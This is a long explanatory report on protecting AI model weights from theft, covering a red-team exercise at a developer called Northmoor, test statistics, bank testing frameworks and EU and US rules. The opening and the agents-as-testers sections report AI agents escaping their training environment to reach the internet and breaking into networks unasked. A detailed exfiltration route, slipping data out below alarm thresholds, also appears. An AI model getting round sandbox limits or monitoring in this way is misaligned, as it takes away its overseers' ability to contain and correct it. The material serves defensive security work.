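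### The agent of 20 September

OpenAI had its next incident less than four weeks after it published its report on Hugging Face. During a training task, an agent that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web got questions through to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong because the network restrictions had a gap.

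The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the run failed to stop automatically. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and they ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. That is about five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for its most severe alerts.

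The published account describes questions to a chatbot and no loss of weights, but a thief could use a delay like that to steal weights. In two and a half hours, Northmoor's outbound cap would let out about 260 megabytes, just over 1 per cent of the smallest copy Northmoor considers useful. Without a cap, a 10-megabyte-per-second connection could send out 90 gigabytes, more than four such copies.

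OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers and abandoned training that model. It also paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further.

### Northmoor's rules for agents

Even rare misbehaviour happens regularly when a company runs enough agents. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so at that rate a developer with 3,000 runs a day would have an incident roughly every eight days. Anthropic's figure comes from hacking tests without the usual safeguards, so the rate should be much lower in ordinary coding work, but Northmoor can't assume it is zero.

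Each AI agent at Northmoor now has its own account, which expires when its task ends and never includes access to the weights. Agents working on different tasks share no credentials or writable folders. An agent that needs more access has to request it from a person.

The first version of this rule produced 140 requests a day, and approvers soon went back to accepting them in seconds. Northmoor kept the rule for the training and research clusters. On the office network, which holds no weights, agents now get a fixed set of permissions at the start of each task, without individual approval for each one.

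## Planning and running a red-team exercise

Northmoor has already tested many of its controls one at a time. It sent false requests to approvers, tried to move a dummy file past the outbound cap and woke analysts at 3 a.m. with realistic alarms. These tests couldn't show whether an attacker could combine small weaknesses in several controls to reach the weights. A red-team exercise can, because the testers choose their own route and most of the defenders don't know they are coming.

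### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What happens | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Specialists search one defined system for flaws | Whether that system has flaws they can find | Weaknesses between systems; whether anyone would notice an attack |
| Bug bounty | The developer pays outsiders who report flaws | Flaws in whatever the public can reach | Nearly everything behind the login |
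| Tabletop drill | Managers and analysts talk through an imagined attack | Whether people know who decides what | Whether the tools work |
| Prompting a model for harmful output | Testers try to get past the model's safeguards | How easily customers could misuse the model | Whether anyone could steal the weights |
| Red-team exercise | A team pursues one goal by any permitted route | Whether a complete route exists, and how fast the defenders react | Most flaws that don't lie on the team's route |

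The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reproduces NIST's distinction between a test's depth (its rigour and detail) and its coverage (the number and type of things it examines). A red-team exercise examines one or two routes in depth but has little coverage. Northmoor pays about $600,000 for an exercise, which would buy penetration tests of ten systems at about $60,000 each. A company with badly out-of-date software should buy the ten tests, because an exercise would mostly show that attackers can use old flaws.

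"Bug bounty" can be as ambiguous as "red-teaming". Anthropic's account of its ASL-3 protections describes a bounty, first run with HackerOne, that paid for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. When a security claim uses either term, readers need to check what the testers attacked.

### What RAND asks for at each level

At SL1, RAND asks only that the developer's own security team look for flaws at least once a year. At SL2, an accredited outside organisation must review the system and carry out a penetration test before the developer considers it secure. The developer also runs a bug bounty and sends its own staff fake phishing emails.

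RAND recommends full red-team exercises from SL3 upward, run by an elite outside team that can imitate the relevant attackers and has enough money for complicated attacks. The developer gives the team the system's design and code, employee logins so that it can play an insider, and any other access that would let it test more of the system. The team pays special attention to the interface to the weights and the login system that protects it. The developer's own staff run penetration tests continuously, and the physical security of the buildings is also tested.

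At SL4, the outside team also needs a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Testers try to get into the place that houses the weights, and researchers keep looking for new attacks on the interfaces. Another team starts on the server that stores the weights, so it can skip the defences against entry and spend all its effort looking for creative ways to get information out.

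SL5 adds a dedicated group that searches for zero-days in anything relevant to the weights, much as Google's Project Zero does for widely used software. Some of that skill is needed by SL4, for which RAND's benchmark is a security team of about 100 people, including experts who can find important new zero-days. Northmoor has 26 security staff and wants to withstand OC4 attackers from January 2028, so it will have to hire many more people or rely heavily on outsiders. Northmoor's first exercise follows the SL3 list.

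### The goal and the attacker

The goal of the exercise should be specific enough that testers and defenders can agree afterwards on whether the team succeeded, and "Try to steal the weights" is too vague for that. Northmoor asks the team to copy a marker file from the training cluster to a machine outside the company. The file contains 20 GB of random numbers, the size of the smallest copy of the weights that Northmoor thinks a thief could use. Northmoor stores and encrypts the file exactly as it does the weights, and the same eight engineers can read it.

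A successful test with the real weights would put them on a contractor's machine, where a real thief might find them. A marker avoids that risk but is less realistic, since it can easily end up with slightly different permissions from the files it stands for. It also can't show whether an intruder could read weights from the memory of a working machine, because no chip ever runs it. Northmoor tests that separately, with a freely available model running on a spare server.

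Northmoor next chooses which attacker the red team will imitate. It picks a criminal group in the OC3 class, the strongest outside attacker its plan currently covers. In that plan, which the chief executive has signed, Northmoor already accepts that an OC4 attack would probably succeed, so imitating a state would mostly confirm a known weakness. It would also show which defence fails first, and Northmoor intends to run such an exercise before 2028, while it can still change its plans for SL4.

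The $600,000 pays for six testers for ten weeks, or 60 person-weeks of work. A group of ten criminals who spent four months attacking Northmoor would put in about 170. The testers therefore need a head start if Northmoor is to learn anything from the exercise about the threat from such a group.

### Where the team starts and what it knows

A red-team exercise most naturally starts outside the company, with no access. This tests every defence, including whether staff fall for phishing emails, and a board can easily understand the result. But the team may spend nine of its ten weeks getting in, leaving one for the defences closest to the weights. Alternatively, the testers can start with a compromised account or laptop. This covers insiders as well as outsiders and skips the least informative part of the exercise, since someone at a company of 500 will eventually click on a malicious link.

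People misread the result when an exercise starts inside. If the testers reach the marker from a lost laptop, they have shown only that the second half of a theft works. If Northmoor estimates a 20 per cent chance of losing such a laptop in a given year, and a 50 per cent chance of success from there, the yearly risk on that route is 10 per cent.

Northmoor gives the red team two weeks to attack from outside, then hands over a researcher's laptop and account regardless of the team's progress. It chooses one of the 12 researchers who are exempt from allowlisting, because a patient attacker would look for someone with that exemption.

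The team also gets Northmoor's network plans and code, as RAND asks at SL3. Without them, the testers would have to discover how the company works, and the exercise would measure how much an attacker's ignorance protects it. That protection is hard to rely on, because former employees know the plans and a criminal group has months to work them out. The documents save the testers perhaps three weeks. To keep track of this advantage, the testers note each time they use something they couldn't have learned from the laptop.

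Giving the plans to outside testers creates a risk. RAND wants developers at SL4 to treat details of the weights' protection as sensitive, but the testers need those details. Their final report will be even more dangerous, because it describes a working route to the weights. Northmoor has the testers work with the plans on loaned laptops that never leave its offices, and it keeps the report on a machine with no network connection.

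### Limits, a stop signal and who is told

RAND's list of attack methods includes extortion and threats to an employee's family, which no legitimate red team can imitate. Northmoor therefore assumes that a threat has worked and gives the team the employee's login.

Whether to test staff with fake bribes is harder to decide. RAND notes that a spy can pose as anyone and tell each employee a story that suits their views, such as an offer to pay them for trying out a new product. Testers could do the same, and RAND's SL4 benchmark includes occasional tests of employees' integrity. RAND says it is unclear how well these tests predict misconduct, though some forms deter it. Northmoor leaves fake bribes out because its confidential line for staff under pressure only works if they trust the security team.

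The written rules also forbid the testers from opening the real weights, reading customers' messages or interfering with fire and cooling equipment. Owners of rented premises must agree to the exercise in advance, and the owners of both data centres do. Northmoor's contract lets its testers onto the reseller's premises, but the machines are in a cloud company's building and the cloud company refuses, so Northmoor has to leave the reseller's copy of the weights out of the exercise.

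Four people know about the exercise: the head of security, the operations manager, a company lawyer and the chief executive. EU rules for banks call such a group the control team. Any of the four can stop the exercise at any time by phoning the tester on duty. When they test this on the first morning, the testers take 50 minutes to stop because the one on duty has switched off his phone for a meeting. A second phone is in place by the afternoon so that the control team has another number to call.

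Northmoor doesn't tell its analysts about the exercise, because it wants to know how they respond on an ordinary day. If testers and defenders worked side by side, an approach called purple teaming, they could try an attack, adjust an alarm and try again within an hour. Northmoor would learn more per day about its alarms this way, but nothing about whether a tired analyst takes them seriously, so it brings the two groups together only after the attack.

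Keeping the exercise secret can be dangerous if a real criminal breaks in during the same ten weeks. The testers therefore log every action within an hour, and the control team checks any serious alarm against the log. If an alarm has no matching entry, the team treats it as real and halts the exercise.

### Ten weeks at Northmoor

| Time | Testers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Day 4 | Send 60 false emails; five employees enter their passwords, but the logins fail without physical security keys | One employee reports an email after nine minutes |
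| Day 9 | A tester dressed as a cleaner comes in through the shared lift lobby and spends 40 minutes on the office floor | Nobody questions him until a guard checks the printed list at the inner door |
| Day 15, 09:00 | Receive the researcher's laptop and account | |
| Day 18, 14:10 | Change the settings of the nightly backup program | An alarm goes off; an analyst closes it after four minutes as routine maintenance |
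| Day 19, 02:00 | The backup program leaves a readable copy of the marker in a temporary folder | |
| Day 19, 03:00 | Pieces of the marker start to leave in the program's status reports, at 0.8 GB a day | |
| Day 21 | | The monthly search for unknown copies finds nothing |
| Day 25, 09:00 | | The 30-day traffic alarm goes off and joins the queue for the next morning |
| Day 26, 08:30 | | An analyst recognises a theft |
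| Day 26, 09:45 | Lose their connection after taking 5.8 GB | The analyst disconnects the training cluster |

RAND cites a precedent for the cleaner's uniform, in which attackers posed as night cleaners at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London and fitted devices that recorded what staff typed. The more worrying part for Northmoor was that nobody on the office floor reported a stranger, because what staff notice only helps if they pass it on. RAND also cites a US Defense Department study in which colleagues had noticed troubling behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data.

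The team stole the weights without logging in to the training cluster, by editing the backup program's entry in an internal store. Machines in the cluster collect their settings from this store, which also supplies approved software, and any researcher could edit the entry. The program was on the allowlist, already ran inside the cluster and had its own access window at 2 a.m., so the key server released the key as usual. The login, network and hardware layers worked as designed but did not stop the theft.

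Northmoor recorded these measures:

- Time to detection was 7.2 days from the first data leaving, and 11 days from the handover of the laptop.
- Containment took a further 75 minutes.
- The testers passed three layers out of four.
- They took 29 per cent of the marker.

Some board members wanted to call this a success because the testers had not extracted the whole marker file, which would have taken 25 days at their pace. But under RAND's rule, the failure of one layer counts as a failure of the system, and three layers had failed because of one settings file. When Northmoor had earlier listed what its layers depend on, it found the directory but missed the store.

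### Comparing notes, fixing and retesting

In the eleventh week, the testers and the analysts spent two days in one room reconstructing the attack from both sets of logs. Neither group could have done this alone. The testers didn't know that their change on day 18 had set off an alarm. The analyst who closed the alarm had seen 14 similar ones that month, all from engineers doing maintenance, and hadn't realised that this one mattered.

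The two groups also calculated what the testers could have done with more time. The 30-day alarm goes off at 5 GB above normal, so a thief who sent out 0.16 GB a day would never trigger it. Copying the whole marker this way would take 125 days, which is too long to test in a ten-week exercise but within the several months an OC3 group has.

The search on day 21 failed because it still flagged only files above 50 GB. Northmoor had shrunk the dummy file to 20 GB for testing the cap, but nobody had updated the search.

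Each finding got an owner and a deadline. Changes to the backup settings now need two people, neither of them a researcher. Before closing an alarm about a change, analysts must phone the person who made it. The search looks for files above 2 GB, and a new alarm goes off at 8 GB above normal over 120 days, so a theft slow enough to avoid it would take at least 300 days. Fixing the lift lobby will take longer because the landlord owns it.

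Two of the testers came back six weeks later. They could no longer touch the backup program, but they could still edit the settings of the program that collects error reports, which came from the same store. Northmoor had fixed only the example in the report, not the underlying weakness. It then restricted access to the entire store and invited the testers back again.

Retesting is the easiest step to cut, because the report is already finished and the testers' time costs money. The two retest visits cost $40,000, about 7 per cent of the cost of the exercise. Without them, Northmoor would have wrongly told its board that it had closed the route.

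### What five failures prove

After the analyst cut them off, the testers spent the remaining weeks testing the layers of defence separately. To test the outbound cap, the control team gave them full control of a server in the training cluster and asked them to send data out faster than the cap allows. All five attempts failed.

These failures need the same caution as the auditor's clean sample of 60 approvals. Five failures rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only success rates above 45 per cent, because at that rate all five attempts would fail with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5 per cent. If the true rate were 20 per cent, the testers would fail all five times in about one exercise out of three.

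| Failed attempts, no successes | Highest success rate still plausible (95 per cent bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At one attempt a week, 299 attempts would take almost six years. The figures also assume that the attempts are independent and resemble those of the real attacker. The same six people made all five of Northmoor's attempts, and they presumably lacked the same skills each time.

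Testing layers separately can give a tighter bound on the chance of theft from the same number of attempts. Forty failed attempts at a complete theft give an upper bound of about 7 per cent. Twenty failed attempts on each of two layers give a bound of about 14 per cent for each layer, so the chance of both failing is at most 0.14 × 0.14, or about 2 per cent. The confidence is a little lower, about 90 per cent, because both bounds have to hold. The calculation works only if the layers share no weakness, and Northmoor had just found a settings file that three of its layers shared. Northmoor therefore needed both kinds of test, because only an attempt at a complete theft can reveal such a link.

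A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one because it proves that a route existed on that day, even if the testers needed luck to find it.

The detection time of 7.2 days is also only one measurement, so it is weak evidence for the seven-day average that Northmoor assumed when it chose its cap. If the chance of detection is the same every day, a single result of 7.2 days fits any true average from about two days to nine months. In this case an alarm with a fixed threshold detected the thief, so another thief working at the same pace would probably take about as long to catch, but one working at a different pace might not.

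### How an exercise can reassure wrongly

The reseller's copy worries Northmoor more than anything the testers attacked. Suppose the routes covered by the exercise carry a 3 per cent yearly chance of theft and the reseller 5 per cent, for a combined chance of 7.9 per cent. Even if the testers found every weakness in scope and Northmoor fixed them all, the chance of theft would still be 5 per cent. Exercises tend to exclude the weak spots because these often belong to another company or run on old equipment that engineers are afraid to disturb. Northmoor lists the exclusions on the first page of the report, above the results, and has told the reseller that it will withdraw the copy unless the cloud company agrees to a test by March.

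The team's skill and size also limit what an exercise can test. An OC4 operation, with 100 people for a year, puts in about 5,200 person-weeks, 87 times as much as Northmoor's testers. An OC5 operation, with 1,000 people for three years, puts in 156,000. No budget can close that gap, so a test that simulates a state attacker has to start by giving the testers administrator accounts, knowledge of the design and perhaps a flaw that engineers have planted to stand in for a zero-day. The developer can then see how well the remaining layers work, but it still can't learn how many zero-days a real attacker has.

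Giving testers internal documents can also leave some defences untested. Northmoor's five decoy folders never raised an alarm, because the testers took the marker's location from the plans and went straight to it. RAND notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective, and the company wasted a chance to find out whether its own decoys work. In the next exercise, two of the six testers will get no documents.

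### What banks have learned

Banks have done this for longer, and under supervision. In Britain, the Bank of England and two other financial regulators run CBEST, which the Bank's *2024 CBEST thematic* says reached its tenth year in 2024. *2021 CBEST thematic findings* describes it as intelligence-led penetration testing. The simulated attacks are tailored to each firm, so the testers imitate the criminals or states that might plausibly attack it. A CBEST test is therefore a red-team exercise by the definitions used for Northmoor.

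The European Central Bank has a similar framework, TIBER-EU (threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests mandatory for certain financial firms and requires the detailed rules to follow TIBER-EU, according to *European Commission adopts Delegated Regulation* (2025), a note by the law firm A&O Shearman. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out those rules, including which firms must take part, when they may use their own staff as testers, what each phase involves from scoping to repairs, and how authorities in one country recognise a test done in another.

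An unofficial guide, *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, summarises the timetable. Testers attack live systems for at least 12 weeks and report within four weeks of finishing. The defenders then have to go through the attack with the testers and write their own report, both within ten weeks. Firms repeat the test at least every three years.

Northmoor's ten weeks would fall short of that minimum. But three years is a long time for an AI developer, which may replace its model and much of its software within a year. Northmoor plans a full exercise every year and a smaller one whenever it opens a new cluster.

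Attacking live systems is the riskiest of these requirements, since a mistake could stop payments. A replica would be safer, but it would leave out weaknesses such as a forgotten server or an overworked analyst. CBEST's findings suggest that such ordinary weaknesses matter a great deal. The news site FIN reported that the 2024 round found continued gaps in firms' basic defences. The next round found them again, and American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* singled out slow software updates and weak control over who can log in and in what role.

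Banks are rich, closely supervised companies with a decade of such tests behind them, yet testers still get in through missing updates. Some banks may be ignoring their test results, but the same faults can also recur because the firms tested can change from one year to the next and every bank keeps adding systems that can have them. The findings support RAND's advice to get the basics working before buying anything exotic.

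The banks' practice of imitating known attackers transfers poorly to AI developers. Banks know a lot about how their attackers work because criminals attack them constantly. AI developers have far fewer public cases to study, so a developer that imitates only documented attacks may prepare for the wrong ones.

The British regulators also publish the lessons of each round of testing for the whole sector. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* presents these lessons without adding new requirements. AI developers could pool their findings in a similar way, so that each of them doesn't have to discover the same weakness, such as a faulty settings store, separately.

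### What AI developers have published

Anthropic says that outside penetration testers and red-teamers regularly simulate attacks on its infrastructure and products to find weaknesses that could expose the weights. Its standard calls for outside experts who "have been recognized in competitive challenges". Success in hacking competitions is decent evidence of technical skill, but weaker evidence that someone can talk their way past a guard or wait four months for the right moment.

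Outside auditors also reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls, and Anthropic says they suggested important improvements. The company has a set process for investigating and fixing problems found in audits. In May 2025 it planned to bring in outside experts more often and to find and fix weaknesses faster.

The account contains no results. It omits the number of exercises, where the testers started, whether they reached the weights and how long the defenders took to notice. The company has good reasons to withhold the routes the testers used, at least until it has closed them, but the starting point and the time to detection would help an attacker much less.

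So far, outsiders have learned more from incidents than from exercises. OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 include dates, missed alarms and the number of servers its agents reached. A good exercise report would contain the same information, but OpenAI published these reports after another company had suffered the damage.

### AI agents as testers

The July incident also showed that agents can do some of a red team's work, since some broke into OpenAI's network without being asked. In its 2025 account, Anthropic mentioned automated red-teaming only for improving the filters on Claude's answers. It used Claude to help review routine code changes and relied on outside experts for simulated attacks on the company.

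Agents are attractive because they make repeated testing cheap. If one attempt by an agent costs Northmoor $200, 300 attempts cost as much as a single penetration test, and the company can repeat them after every major software change. The leak-testing program in RAND's SL4 benchmark is a primitive version of this, but an agent can vary its approach when the obvious routes out are blocked.

Attempts by copies of the same model aren't independent, because every copy has the same gaps in its knowledge. If the model has never come across a particular kind of flaw, the three-hundredth attempt will miss it just like the first. Three hundred failures therefore don't bring the bound down to 1 per cent, as they would if the attempts were independent.

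Northmoor therefore tests its agents on a flaw it already knows about. It rebuilt the old settings store in a replica of its network and gave the agents the same starting laptop as the human team. The agents reached the marker in four of 50 runs, or 8 per cent. At that rate, they would have about a 98 per cent chance of finding a similar flaw in another 50 runs. Nobody can tell how many of the flaws still in the network are similar, so Northmoor plants a different flaw every month and records which kinds the agents miss.

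The agents work only on the replica, never on the live network. After the incidents of 2026, in which agents left their test environments and reached other companies' systems, Northmoor doesn't trust written limits to contain them. The replica contains the marker but no weights, its logins don't work anywhere else, and it has no cable to the outside. The stop signal is a switch that cuts the power. Two engineers check the isolation before each run. This check takes about an hour and has become the most expensive part of the test.

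## Checking a developer's claims from outside

Northmoor's red-team report is the best evidence about its security, but customers, investors and the public can't see it because it would also help a thief. If Northmoor published the threshold of its 30-day traffic alarm, a patient thief would stay just below it. But outsiders have to take Northmoor's word that the alarm exists unless it publishes something.

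An outsider checking a developer's claims most needs to know the class of attacker the plan covers, the testers' starting point, the sites they couldn't test and the number of open exceptions. These details help a thief much less than alarm thresholds, network plans and the names of equipment suppliers, which are directly useful in an attack.

A developer can also show the sensitive details in confidence to someone who publishes only a conclusion. Outsiders then have to trust that person, who becomes another target for attackers. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026. When a journalist asked how the Commission would keep such access out of the wrong hands, its spokesperson gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

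### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence is strong if a badly protected company would struggle to produce it. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that a developer can or can't stop OC3 attackers, RAND's third class, which includes criminal groups and insiders. The last column of the table shows how confident she should be that the developer can stop them after she sees each kind of evidence.

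| Evidence | What it leaves unproved | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent ("we take security seriously") | Whether the company has done anything | 51% |
| List of controls | Whether they work, and whether they cover every copy of the weights | 54% |
| Certificate, such as ISO 27001 | Which attackers the controls would stop | 60% |
| Auditor's opinion | Anything the company didn't ask the auditor to examine | 68% |
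| Independent exercise with a published summary | Routes outside its scope; more capable attackers; later changes | 80% |

The percentages come from guesses about how often well-protected and badly protected developers could produce each item. For the list of controls, the guess is that 95 per cent of well-protected developers and 80 per cent of badly protected ones could publish one, which gives 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or 54 per cent. For the exercise, the guess is that a well-protected developer would keep the testers out 80 per cent of the time and a badly protected one 20 per cent.

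Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. His June 2026 testimony to a US House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), gives a typical list of important ways to secure advanced AI, namely layered defences, internal reviews, penetration testing, red-teaming, access controls and continuous monitoring. The list was reasonable advice for Congress, but it doesn't show which members use these controls or how well they work.

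Even an exercise is weak evidence if the company chooses which results to publish. A badly protected developer that runs four independent exercises has a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of passing at least one, and can publish only that one. A reader who sees a single pass and doesn't know about the other three exercises should be only 63 per cent confident that the developer is well protected, barely more than after seeing a certificate. Northmoor has therefore promised to publish a summary of every exercise, and it tells its auditor about each one before it starts.

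### Does Anthropic meet its own standard?

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. The policy's ASL-3 standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the attackers it covers include corporate espionage teams. Habryka inferred that Claude's weights run in many data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, based on the regions where those companies offer the model.

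He argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. A competent team could then probably extract the weights. He cited a paper by Anthropic on what data centres would need to prevent this, and said most of its recommendations were not yet standard practice.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he thought Anthropic's security commitments were unrealistically aggressive. But he argued that a policy that names a class of attacker should protect against that class, whether or not its members are likely to try.

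Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections cover all the company's deployment environments, including cloud ones. Habryka asked whether this meant none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with executives' support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed this concern.

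Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve a theft. For models of that capability, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups.

### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's defence depends on whether people at a cloud company can count as Anthropic's insiders. The policy defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". The two sides read this definition differently. The table applies each reading to a technician who can reach the machines but has no permission to read the weights.

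| Who is a sophisticated insider | The technician | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own staff with such access (Habryka's reading) | Covered by the standard | Anthropic must be able to stop the theft |
| Anyone who can reach the machines | Excluded | Anthropic complies, but the promise is much weaker |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's reading) | Covered by the standard | Anthropic must be able to stop the theft |

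Habryka estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought fewer of the excluded people would be outside Anthropic than inside it. He cited a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to support counting partners' staff as insiders. He later said that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently.

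That concession weakens Anthropic's defence. If only people with authorised access are excluded, most data-centre staff are back in scope, and Anthropic has to be able to stop them. Karnofsky had the impression that it could, but he said the judgement wasn't his to make and he didn't know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' controls.

Another commenter argued that well-run cloud companies already prevent such thefts. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that no employee can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections. Both points can be true, because a system can stop administrators from reading data and still fail against someone who opens the machine.

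### What "highly protected" means

The word "most" is also a problem. Suppose 100 corporate espionage teams might want Claude's weights, and three of them work for companies that host Claude. Anthropic could be highly protected against most of the 100 and still lose the weights to one of those three.

"Highly protected" could describe either the strength of the defences or the overall risk. Suppose a host has a 6 per cent chance of attempting a theft in a given year and a 90 per cent chance of success if it tries. The yearly chance of theft is then 5.4 per cent, which some people would call high protection even though the defences would fail against nine attempts in ten. Karnofsky's doubts about the hosts' motives concern the overall risk, while Habryka was asking about the defences.

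Habryka has the better case on the wording, since the policy lists attackers by type and doesn't limit its promise to those with a strong motive. He hasn't shown that Anthropic broke the promise, because he had to infer from outside how the data centres protect the machines. The question still matters under Anthropic's 2026 policy, which uses ASL-3 protections as the minimum for some models.

Anthropic could settle most of this by defining "insider" and publishing how many people at each host can read the weights and how many have only physical access to the machines. Outside testers could then start at each host with a technician's badge and an administrator's account, and try to extract an openly available model from a running machine of the type that serves Claude. Anthropic could publish which hosts took part, which refused, and whether the testers succeeded, without revealing their methods.

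Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy. He also concluded that including so much detail was probably a bad idea, because nobody can be confident in advance which measures will reduce risk most. A vaguer policy would be easier for the company to follow, but outsiders would find it harder to check compliance. Habryka replied that a policy can contain less detail and still define its terms clearly.

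### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect those models, and the hardware they run on, against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk.

Developers can choose to meet this duty by following the security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), although doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models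 might pass the threshold within a few years.

Unlike many company policies, the code specifies a minimum set of attackers. Each signatory has to plan for insiders and for outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. These outside groups match RAND's OC3 class almost exactly. The code counts senior managers, senior researchers and AI models that copy themselves out as insider threats, so a signatory can't exclude staff who have access to the weights, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did. Employees of a cloud host who attacked the weights would probably count as insiders too, which would put them in scope under the code.

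The code's measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, 256-bit encryption, background checks, limits on output, and a review of access at least every six months. A developer can use a different measure if it explains how the substitute achieves the same aim. Several measures, including confidential computing and red-teaming, apply only "as appropriate". The code calls for independent security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, so a developer that rates its own team highly can avoid providing one of the stronger kinds of evidence.

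These duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. They also end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

The code partly solves the problem of secrecy by having developers give the details to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model, the developer reports which attackers it plans to stop, what measures it has taken and how they compare with guidance such as RAND's. The developer also includes any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office sees the developer's report without redactions unless national security law requires them, while the public gets at most a summary.

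Developers must report a theft of weights to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. If Northmoor took seven days to notice a theft, the AI Office might not hear of it until 12 days after the first data left. The developer must also submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Brussels starts asking questions

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

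The Commission sent its first requests for information later that month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The set sent to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and training data. The security questions were in the other set, which asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they protect those models against physical, human and AI-related risks, how they monitor them, and what outside evaluations they have had.

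The Commission didn't initially name the recipients of its requests for information, but the cash.ch headline *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic. As of 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, Arab 48 reported, and the requests did not themselves establish that any company had broken the law.

When the Commission requests information, the company describes its own security. Because it can be fined for false or incomplete answers, its account is more reliable than a press release. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can run its own evaluation of the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Testing what a model can do won't show whether somebody could steal its weights, so the experts would also need to examine the developer's systems.

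The AI Office may not have enough people for that. It added 38 staff as enforcement began, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. A report by the organisation Pour Demain found that the Office's planned staffing and budget looked inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could save investigators months of work if, for example, an engineer reports that a company's access list is wrong.

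### American laws and the White House accord

The American rules rely more on what companies choose to publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". It doesn't specify how capable those parties might be, so a company can comply with a plan that would stop only amateurs, if it describes the plan honestly. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether the company follows its framework. If a dispute like the one over ASL-3 arose under SB 53, the state's attorney general could take it to court.

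Under SB 53, a developer must report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, and then normally has 15 days to do so. Most thefts would never meet that condition, or would meet it long after the weights were stolen.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. The audits' value will depend on whether the auditors test the defences or only read documents about them.

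On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Attacker named | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code | Developers of models with systemic risk | In the code: insiders and groups like OC3, at least | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
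| California, SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Only "internal or external parties" | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | No specific class | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
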